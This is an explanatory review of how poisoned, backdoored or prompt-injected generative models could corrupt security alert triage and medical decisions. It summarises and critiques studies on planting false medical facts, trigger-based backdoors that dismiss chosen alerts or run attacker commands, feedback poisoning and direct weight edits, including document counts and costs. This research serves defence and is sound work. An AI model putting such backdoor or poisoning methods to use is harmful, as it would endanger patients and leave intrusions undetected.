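# Harms from compromised generative models in security triage and medical diagnosis

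## What a compromised model is and how its advice becomes a decision

Generative models are programs that have learned, from very large collections of text or images, to produce new text in answer to whatever someone feeds them. Hospitals use them to summarize records, draft notes and suggest diagnoses. Security teams use them to sort warnings of possible intrusions and to explain the evidence behind each one. In both places the model provides decision support, meaning software that advises a person, or another program, on a decision about a particular case. A compromised model is one whose weights, training data or hidden instructions someone has altered to change its outputs. (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that govern how it responds.)

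A compromised model's output causes harm only when someone relies on it to make a bad decision, such as closing a warning about a real break-in or skipping a test that a patient needed, or when another program acts on it with nobody watching. How much damage an alteration can do therefore depends on where in the workflow the output arrives and who looks at the case afterwards.

### One alert in a security operations centre

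A security operations centre is the team that monitors an organization's systems for intrusions and responds to them. Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, divides its work into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging the resulting alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to confirmed threats. Triage means sorting cases by urgency, so that some get attention first and others get none.

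Suppose an employee in an accounts department receives an emailed invoice from an unfamiliar sender and reports it. The report creates an alert. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts usually divide the work that follows. A tier 1 analyst judges whether the alert is justified or a false alarm and sets its priority. Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth whatever tier 1 escalates. Tier 3 analysts spend most of their time looking for threats that have not triggered an alert, and take over when tier 2 cannot identify or stop an attack.

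A model can now do the tier 1 work on this email. Microsoft sells an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task by itself. As soon as the alert appears, the agent assigns it to itself, examines the evidence and issues a verdict. If the verdict is "malicious", the case stays open for an analyst to investigate. If it is "false alarm", the agent marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. Either way, the agent writes an explanation into the case file, and analysts can filter the queue to see everything it has handled.

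The verdict therefore determines whether an analyst sees the case at all. If the case stays open, the written explanation may be the first account of the evidence that the analyst reads, and in tools that also rank alerts, the ranking determines how soon she reads it. Analysts are much more likely to catch a harmless email marked as malicious than a real attack marked as harmless, because the attack leaves the queue and its explanation is stored in a record that they may never open.

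Few teams have time to go back and open such records. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for this work. The median organization received about 100 alerts a day, a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average, and the average organization left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. CIO Dive reports a survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by another vendor, Crogl, in which enterprises received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and detected and investigated 37% of them. Both sponsors sell a remedy for overload, and the gap between their figures is a reason not to treat either set as precise. In both surveys, though, a large share of alerts got no human attention, even without any tampering.

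### One patient in a consultation

In medicine, a 60-year-old woman might come to a clinic because she is tired and gets out of breath on the stairs. A model condenses her record from hundreds of pages to one. The doctor reads that page, talks to her, listens to her chest and enters the findings. The model then returns a list of possible causes, with anaemia at the top and heart failure some way down. The doctor orders a blood test, and perhaps an ultrasound of the heart, and decides on treatment when the results come back. The model may then draft the patient's take-home instructions.

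The summary determines which parts of the patient's history the doctor sees without searching, including whether she sees an old drug reaction. The list affects which causes she considers, and so which tests she orders. If the list omits heart failure and nobody orders the ultrasound, there will be no result to contradict the list. Closing a security alert has the same effect, because without an investigation nobody finds evidence that closing it was a mistake.

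A patient can tell the doctor directly about the drug reaction and will come back if she gets worse, whereas an analyst learns nearly everything about an alert through software. A doctor also normally signs the order, but how much protection this gives depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

### Altered models and manipulated inputs

An organization can adapt an existing model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that new drafts follow the house style.

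Data poisoning means placing false or mislabelled examples in the data a model learns from. If a model is trained on a hospital's letters and someone adds fake ones that give the wrong dose of a drug, the model may learn that dose and repeat it to everyone who asks.

A backdoor is a narrower problem, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. For example, an alert-sorting model might work normally except that it dismisses any alert naming one particular computer. The trigger is that computer's name. In medicine, a trigger could be as ordinary as a patient's age group, and the attacker would then never need to alter a patient's record, because the targeted patients' records would already contain the trigger. Poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor, but poisoning can also cause harm without a trigger, as the wrong dose example shows.

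Prompt injection is the use of text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, such as a line in a fraudulent email telling any software that checks the message to report it as safe. The model's weights do not change, and the same model may handle the next email correctly. Strictly speaking, a model misled in this way is not compromised. Prompt injection still belongs to the same subject because it corrupts the same decisions and attackers have already used it.

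Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, also distinguish poisoning, which embeds false associations in a model's parameters during training, from attacks that manipulate specific inputs when the model is in use. A poisoner needs access to the training data but can then wait, and every user of the model inherits the flaw. An attacker using prompt injection only needs to get the model to read their text, which is easy when its job is to read suspicious emails. Removing a malicious email ends that attack, but a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone retrains or replaces it.

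In some systems, the distinction between a compromised model and a manipulated input is less clear. Microsoft's agent can store an analyst's correction as a "lesson" and use it as supporting evidence when a similar email arrives. A false lesson would not change the model's weights, but it would carry over from case to case, so it is closer to an altered hidden instruction than to a single manipulated input. Microsoft limits the risk by requiring an authorized user to apply each lesson explicitly, and offers the feature only for email alerts.

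### Chosen failures and ordinary errors

Models make many mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. Rieger and colleagues gave 178 hand-labelled alerts to eight general-purpose language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Ai2, and asked each model to separate true from false positives and to rank the alerts from low to critical. Several models caught a large share of the real threats. They did worse at ranking, and even the models that found most of the serious alerts also marked many lesser ones as serious. A much simpler statistical classifier achieved the best overall balance between catching threats and avoiding false alarms when separating true from false positives. Nobody had attacked any of these systems, so a planted failure would have to be distinguished from ordinary errors like these.

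A compromised model might hardly stand out. A model that sorts 10,000 alerts a month with 95% accuracy makes 500 mistakes. If an attacker needs five particular alerts dismissed, the compromise adds at most five more, and accuracy falls no lower than 94.95%. This is called a targeted failure, because the added errors are confined to cases the attacker chose and performance elsewhere stays normal. The change in average accuracy is almost impossible to notice, even though those five alerts may be the only ones that mattered that month.

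Planted failures also occur together. Suppose an intrusion sets off five alerts and an uncompromised model wrongly dismisses one real threat in ten. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of missing all five would be one in 100,000. Alerts from one intrusion tend to resemble each other, so the mistakes are correlated and the true chance is higher, perhaps much higher. Still, having several chances to notice an intrusion protects defenders. A backdoor can remove that protection if its trigger appears in all five alerts. It can likewise undermine a second opinion in a hospital if the second doctor consults the same model.

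A hospital that tests a model on past cases before adopting it will find nothing wrong if none of those cases contains the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined radiology model, used across a hospital network, that misses early lung cancers more often in certain groups of patients. The cause is about 250 poisoned images in a training set of a million. Nobody suspects an attack because the errors look like existing inequalities in health care.

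The example is hypothetical, as are all eight attack scenarios in the paper, which labels them projections rather than documented incidents. Ordinary models can also fail systematically for particular groups when their training data covers those groups badly. A cluster of errors alone is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and the only difference between an attack and an accident may be whether somebody chose where the errors would fall.

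### Corrupted decisions and false beliefs

Misinformation causes harm when someone believes a false claim and acts on it. A compromised model can cause harm this way, for instance by convincing a doctor that an unsafe dose is safe. But it can also cause a wrong decision without deceiving anyone. When an agent closes the alert about the false invoice, no analyst comes to believe that the email was harmless, because no analyst has seen it.

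Security teams already miss important alerts because they have too many to review. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, meaning that it involved a risk to customer data or a threat to bring down systems or disrupt business. For 34%, this had happened three or more times in twelve months. Tampering with a model would add to these cases and let an outsider choose which alerts are missed.

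Prescription renewal is the nearest medical counterpart. In January 2026 the state of Utah announced a pilot in which an autonomous AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions on request. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the review comes afterwards, according to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems. Pharmacists can still refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, but when the review comes afterwards, a patient could collect and take a drug that no longer suited her before any doctor had reviewed her case.

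The remedies therefore differ. Telling a misinformed doctor the right dose corrects the belief and may correct the next prescription. When a case was closed without anyone holding a false belief, someone has to find it and reopen it, and by then the intruder may have moved on or the patient may have taken the drug.

### Tools that advise and tools that close cases

Clinicians have so far used AI mostly for advice and drafting. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), and 72% of those who answered the relevant question said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were uncertain which tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%. The share using AI to summarize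 patients' charts rose from 12% in 2024 to 28%, and the share using it to assist diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%. The survey covered AI in general, so some of that 17% may be using older image-reading software.

Use has kept growing since. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that the share of nurses using AI daily doubled to 32%, though mainly for patient education, communication and administration.

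Figures specific to generative models are older. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic health record in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports on a market-research survey of 120 US health systems, in which 75% used at least one AI application of any kind, up from 59% in 2025.

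Estimates of AI use in security teams vary with the question asked. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% used AI or machine learning, a category that includes much besides generative models. Only 36% had made it a defined part of their operations. The other 43% used it outside any defined workflow, which Crowley links to a lack of consistent checking. Kohgadai asked a narrower question, whether a team runs AI in its security operations centre today, and 40% said yes. Use of agents, the kind of tool most likely to act, grew 118% in a year, according to a vendor-contributed article in The Hacker News (2026) that draws on a survey of roughly 200 centres but does not give the starting level.

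Kohgadai's survey is the one that separates advice from action:

| What teams allow the AI to do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a human carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions by itself | 30% |
| Carry out medium-risk actions as well | 13% |
| Operate with no supervision | 0% |

Forty-three percent of respondents let software take at least some actions without waiting for a person. Fifty-seven percent require a human to review every verdict before a case closes, and the rest reported no such rule. These are a vendor's numbers, and respondents may have described their policy rather than what happens on a busy night shift.

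Hospitals also use generative models for security triage, since they have networks to defend. Microsoft advertises that its triage agent saves St. Luke's University Health Network nearly 200 hours a month by automatically handling thousands of false phishing alerts. The agent's triage of reported emails is generally available, while its triage of cloud and identity alerts is still in preview.

In patient care, tools that complete a case by themselves remain rare, but Utah's pilot of Doctronic, an AI system for renewing prescriptions, is worth watching. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request and the office had received no report of a serious safety incident. A third-party report on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)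 had identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small; the state has started an independent review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah had pilots with four companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

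## How false knowledge and hidden triggers get into a model

Many people can change a model before a hospital or a security team uses it. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer trains it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The developer or a customer then fine-tunes it, often on examples that staff or contractors wrote. Some companies keep adjusting it based on users' ratings. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, change them and publish a new version.

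Each step gives different people a chance to alter the model, with very different amounts of control. Someone who edits the weights can choose which fact to change, while someone who posts false articles online cannot be sure that a model will learn from them.

### Web text

Pretraining is the stage most open to outsiders, because it uses web pages and anyone can publish one. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of false medical text at this stage. The study used The Pile, a popular public training dataset that combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, court opinions and medical papers.

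In their supplement, Alber and colleagues classify seven of The Pile's 22 datasets as vulnerable, meaning that people could add text to them without serious review. The largest concern is Common Crawl, a copy of pages from across the open web. Most of The Pile's medical terms come from PubMed, a library of biomedical research, but Common Crawl supplies a significant share. Alber and colleagues count Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, but they acknowledge that a well-timed false edit could still end up in a training set. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, an attacker could also hide a fake article in a web page so that human visitors never notice it.

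The team put false articles directly into the training data instead of posting them online. The experiment therefore shows what happens once such text is in the data, but doesn't measure how often it would get in.

### The medical poisoning experiment

The team chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile refers to these topics more than 14 million times. The team attacked some topics and kept others as controls. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote 150,000 false articles within 24 hours. The articles imitated the style of research papers and contradicted accepted medical practice.

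The main experiment compared seven models, each with 1.3 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights, whose number is the usual measure of its size). Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, the word fragments into which a model divides text. One model trained on clean data. For each of the other six, false articles about one of the three fields made up either 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens.

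To judge harm, the team had the models complete short phrases about a topic, such as its risks or treatment. People then read hundreds of the passages and marked the harmful ones. The poisoned models more often wrote harmful passages about the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, also about medical subjects that the attack had not targeted.

The best-known figure comes from a larger model trained on a smaller share of false text. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens and replaced one million of them, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. The 2,000 articles this required cost $5 to generate. The paper reported a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content", as quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*.

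That wording could mean a relative rise or a rise in percentage points, and the statistics strongly suggest percentage points. Carew, a physician who summarized the paper for colleagues, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. If a clean model wrote harmful passages 10% of the time, a relative rise of 4.8% would bring the rate to about 10.5%, and reviewers would have had to read more than 20,000 passages from each model for a gap that small to give that P value. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would require only a few hundred, which is about what the team read. The poison therefore probably added about five harmful passages per hundred.

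That is a real effect for $5, but the P value of 0.038 is not far below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the study used only one training collection. The attack is also untargeted, because it has no trigger and the attacker cannot choose which reader gets one of the five bad passages. That might be enough for an anti-vaccine campaigner or a vandal, but not for somebody who wanted one particular patient misdiagnosed.

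Some accounts also overstate the result. NYU Langone reported that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the supplement describes only models that the team trained itself. The paper only estimates what a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 would take, and nobody has run that attack. TechSpot quotes the estimate as 40,000 articles and less than $100.

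### Why the medical tests missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) the team used. MedQA and two parts of MMLU, a broader test, cover clinical knowledge and the material of professional medical exams. MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA consists of yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts.

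All five supply the possible answers, and a model passes a question by giving the right option the highest probability. Suppose that poisoning raises the probability of a false statement about a vaccine from 2% to 7%. The right option still has the highest probability, so the score does not change. When the model writes freely, though, it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the false statement now appears in about 7 of every 100 passages.

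MedMCQA covers more than 2,000 health care topics, so few of its questions are likely to touch on any one attacked subject. PubMedQA gives the model the abstract that contains the answer, so it tests reading more than memory. Models this small may also do so badly on doctors' exams that their scores could not fall much further.

Three common remedies also failed to reduce the harmful passages significantly. The team told the 0.001% model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful answers. It also gave that model relevant PubMed abstracts to read before answering, and it fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model (0.1%) on 16,407 sound medical questions and answers. A screen that checks a model's output against a database of medical relationships did catch most of the harmful passages. The three remedy trials were rough and used models not trained to follow instructions, and the team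 acknowledges in the supplement that a model with such training might respond better.

Screening the data before training is hard for people, too. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test in which two doctoral candidates in medicine searched for planted falsehoods among 200 medical texts. When 20 of the texts were false, their average score was 0.49, where 1 means finding every false text and flagging no true ones. When only two were false, it was 0.09. The test had only two participants, and the falsehoods were meant for a reference library that a model consults while answering, not for training data. But someone checking training data by eye would face the same task on a much larger scale.

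### How many documents a backdoor needs

The projection for LLaMA 2 assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, so bigger models need more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption and found it wrong for the backdoor they studied. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

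Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents reliably planted the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents did not reliably plant it in any model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A plausible explanation is that the extra clean text dilutes the poison in larger models, but these models also need fewer examples to learn something, and the two effects offset each other.

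The models learned to write gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure from how unpredictable each next token is. It would be of little use for harming patients, because a doctor who asked for a list of diagnoses and got a page of random characters would know at once that something was wrong and would work without the tool. An attacker who wants heart failure left off the list needs the model to give a fluent, plausible answer that is wrong only in that respect, and Souly and colleagues did not try to plant that behaviour. Their result therefore lends little support to Abtahi and colleagues' radiology scenario, even though both involve about 250 poisoned items.

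The researchers also tested a trigger that made a partly trained model switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes". It says earlier research found that planting flaws in computer code or getting past a model's safety rules was harder than making a model produce gibberish.

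Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into a particular company's training data, rather than writing enough of them. How hard it is to get them in remains disputed. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or roughly 0.27% of one representative training collection. That is far more than any of these experiments needed for pretraining, but it is only an estimate of what an attacker could do, and a developer might still filter the text out.

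### Backdoors that outlast later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but this safety training may not remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a behaviour much more dangerous than gibberish.

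Researchers built three models from scratch using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from China, and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then put each model through three more stages of training on clean data, which turned it into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the model run a command of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appeared.

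The attack success rate in this study is the share of test requests containing the trigger for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. After all the clean training, the rates for the stronger of two ways of writing the poison were:

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's own requests | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
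| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The natural trigger was a kind of text that a particular organization's computers would already contain. It worked far better than the rare trigger, and also worked on examples that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. Natural triggers are more worrying for a hospital or security team because the attacker needs no access to the system once the model is in use. The poisoned models behaved normally on ordinary requests. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter versions averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

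Each request got 32 tries, so these percentages overstate how often a request made only once would go wrong. They are a fair measure for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, but not for a model that reads an alert once and issues one verdict, because the attacker then gets only one try.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% is also high. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the rare trigger succeeded on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The attack that made models produce gibberish worked with 250 documents, a tenth as many, so 250 is not a general threshold. The number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much clean training follows.

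All three models are small by the standards of late 2026. Attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, so Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Testing this would require pretraining a poisoned model at that scale, which they could not afford. The planted behaviour was also a fixed command, so it is still unknown whether poisoned web text could teach a model something that needs judgement, such as playing down one kind of intrusion in convincing prose.

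### Fine-tuning data

Fewer people can reach fine-tuning data. They include the staff who collect it, the contractors who write or label examples, and anyone who has broken into its storage. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate a contractor, but that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied poisoning web pages.

An insider who can alter fine-tuning data has more influence over a model than someone who can alter only its pretraining data. A fine-tuning set may hold a few thousand examples, compared with billions of words of pretraining data, and its examples resemble the model's daily work. A security team's set might consist of old alerts and the verdicts that analysts gave them. An insider who changes a few hundred of those verdicts directly affects how the model learns to triage alerts.

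Souly and colleagues ran this kind of attack on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. The attack success rate was the share of these requests that the model answered when the trigger was added. For Llama, the rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

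More recent work complicates the rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to answer in German when the user had a particular first name. When the training set was fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. Google's small Gemma 3 4B model never learned the behaviour from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, however long the training lasted, but did learn it from about 50,000. Adding clean data could strengthen the backdoor, but when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened it again.

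One possible reason is that a backdoor combines a planted behaviour with a condition that triggers it, and clean examples help the model learn when the behaviour does not apply. Whatever the reason, a hospital that suspects its fine-tuning data has been poisoned cannot rely on adding clean examples to fix the problem, and an attacker cannot assume that a fixed amount of poisoned data will work.

Clinical researchers often adapt a shared public model, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out. The adapted model can inherit a flaw from the public one and acquire another from the hospital's records. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, planted backdoors in models that classify clinical notes, using triggers inserted into the notes. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language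 models* covers poisoned fine-tuning of generative models on patient notes. A model that classifies security alerts could be poisoned in the same way.

### User feedback

Many AI services let users mark an answer as good or bad. The company collects these votes and periodically retrains the model to make answers like the approved ones more likely. Developers have tended to regard this as low-risk because they expected other users' votes to outweigh any one person's, and because they thought feedback affected a model's tone more than its knowledge.

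*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) challenged both assumptions. In its scenario, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker cannot write the answers that the model trains on, but can steer it towards producing a false statement and then approve that statement. The researchers simulated these votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and retrained two 7-billion-parameter models. Hundreds of poisoned votes were enough to plant facts about an invented animal, false financial news and insecure coding habits. The false claims then came up in conversations quite unlike the ones in which the attacker had voted.

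To find out how much feedback training could change the model at all, the researchers first put false answers directly into 10% of the 2,000 training examples, which an ordinary user could not do. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. These rates are an upper limit for an attack that uses only votes. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

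Two hundred bad votes in 2,000 would be a very large share for a chatbot with millions of users, whose operator may also filter feedback before using it. For a tool that learns from the ratings of a few dozen doctors or analysts, the same share could come from one disgruntled employee or one stolen account. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a tool, but their result suggests that a small specialized service that retrains on its users' votes should check those votes as carefully as its other training data.

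### Edited weights

All the routes so far work through training, so the attacker can't be sure the model will learn what they intended. An attacker who has the model's weights can edit them directly instead. Han, Nebelung and colleagues did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), before Alber and colleagues published their study. They replaced a medical fact with a chosen falsehood by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer.

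The method relies on the finding that a model stores many facts as associations in particular layers, such as the association between insulin and high blood sugar. Han and colleagues calculated the change to the weights that would make the model link insulin with low blood sugar instead. Giving insulin to a patient with low blood sugar could be fatal, since it lowers blood sugar further.

They repeated this for 1,025 biomedical facts, using four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Meditron, a medical model. After an edit, the probability of the correct statement fell and that of the false one rose sharply, even when the researchers rephrased the question. The falsehood also affected related answers. After an edit linked nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, with high blood sugar, the model consistently described the drug as a treatment for high blood sugar. General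 language ability, measured by how well the models predicted ordinary text, stayed the same.

In another test the researchers wrote false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited them into Llama 3. The edited model gave a different answer from the original 36% of the time, though some of the original answers may already have been wrong. The edits often left the answer unchanged, even though the researchers had written each false statement with a particular question in mind.

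Editing a model gives an attacker far more precision than the method used in the vaccine experiment. He chooses which fact to change, and he doesn't need false articles or have to wait for a developer to collect them. But he does need access to the model's weights. The weights of the leading commercial models sit on their developers' servers, so an outsider would first have to steal or corrupt them there. Han and colleagues expect hospitals to favour open models, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. An employee with access to the stored file could edit such a model, and so could anyone who handles it before the hospital downloads it.

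### Models shared on public hubs

Most organizations that use open models get them from a public hub, a website where anyone can upload or download models. The largest is Hugging Face. Han and colleagues describe a typical chain in which one group downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result for others to build on. A change to an early model in that chain can pass to every model built on it. An attacker who uploads a model has full control over its training and can use any of the methods above. He then only has to persuade people to choose his version.

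Many uploads are adapters, small files that adjust an existing model for a particular task. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them, including some for classifying security data, and users often use one after at most a quick check. The paper also shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no institution reviews adapters before people use them, and that reading the weights directly reveals little about hidden behaviour. The review also describes an attack on six public adapters that did not require their original training data.

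Attackers have already used public hubs in a cruder way, by putting ordinary malware inside model files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that security researchers found files on these hubs that ran malicious code as soon as someone opened them. The hubs responded with safer file formats and automatic scanners, which check what a file does when it loads. A model that has learned to dismiss certain alerts loads normally and passes the scan, because its backdoor is entirely in its weights.

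## Alert triage: a model trained to dismiss chosen alerts

An intruder would gain most from a triage model that dismissed the alerts they triggered and handled all others correctly. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tried to train such a model in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*.

### The scenario and the experiment

Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team at an organization that runs critical infrastructure. The team keeps most of its data on its own computers and sends only the alerts that look genuine to more powerful tools in the cloud. About 90% of its alerts need no investigation, so it uses an open model to filter them out. In a trial of a few months, the model cuts thousands of alerts to a few hundred and misses almost no real threats. The team then finds a fine-tuned version of the model that scores higher on a security benchmark, and switches to it. Somebody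 has poisoned that version so it dismisses every alert from a user called Alice.

The trial gave the team good reason to trust the old model, but the team knows only the new model's benchmark score. The cloud tools might have caught the mistake, but they never receive alerts that the model dismisses.

The experiment was much simpler. The researchers made up alerts, each with a user's name and a line of text about a suspicious program on a computer. The main set had 1,000 alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. To poison it, they added 100 malicious alerts from Alice labeled "benign", and they kept another 100 of her malicious alerts for testing. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to answer with only one of two labels.

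| Version of the model | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Both poisoned models labelled all of Alice's malicious test alerts benign, an attack success rate of 100%. Karlsen and Eilertsen call this "a perfect, reliable backdoor", but the accuracy figures give some reason to doubt that it was a backdoor.

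### Did the models learn to ignore Alice, or everyone?

The untuned models were wrong about more than four alerts in five. Only about 15% of the alerts were malicious, so a model that called every alert malicious would be right about 15% of the time. The untuned models probably called nearly every alert malicious. A model that flags everything never dismisses an alert from Alice or anyone else, so its 0% miss rate is weak evidence that it was unbiased.

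Poisoning may have made both models call every alert benign. If the untuned Qwen model scored 17.3% by calling every test alert malicious, then 82.7% of the alerts were benign, and a model that called them all benign would score 82.7%. Both poisoned models scored exactly that, although they differ in size and come from different companies. All six accuracy figures fit a test set of 150 alerts, 26 of them malicious, although the split described in the paper implies 100 alerts. Calling every alert benign is the simplest explanation for the poisoned models' scores, and if it is correct, they dismissed Alice's alerts along with everyone else's, regardless of her name.

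The training data could easily have had this effect. After the poisoning, 100 of the 250 alerts in the full set that described malicious activity (40%) were labeled "benign", and most alerts in the dataset were benign anyway. A model could use the name to distinguish those 100 alerts from the other 150, but if it ignored the name, it would be training on alarming text that often had a benign label.

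This is an inference from the totals, and a model could get 124 of 150 alerts right in other ways. Checking it would require the share of other users' malicious alerts that the poisoned models dismissed, which Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report. A low share would mean they built a targeted backdoor, while a share close to 100% would mean they built a broken classifier, which the team in their scenario would soon notice because it would stop getting alerts.

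The clean Qwen model is a poor baseline too. It already dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so poisoning added only 29 percentage points, compared with 80 for Llama. The clean model may have missed most threats from any user. If the test set had 150 alerts, its 86% accuracy means only five more correct answers than calling every alert benign. If it also raised no false alarms, it caught just five of the 26 malicious alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen instead take the 71% as a sign that Qwen found Alice's alerts inherently difficult.

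### A weak baseline

Karlsen and Eilertsen stress that the poisoned models were about 4.5 times as accurate as the untuned ones. That is a low bar, because calling every alert benign would score 85% on their main dataset. The poisoned Llama model was 13.3 percentage points less accurate than its clean version, and the poisoned Qwen model was 3.3 points less accurate. The scenario requires a poisoned model that beats one the team already finds useful, which the experiment doesn't provide.

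Untuned models can also do far better than 18%. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 100 alerts, half of them real threats, and got 98 right.

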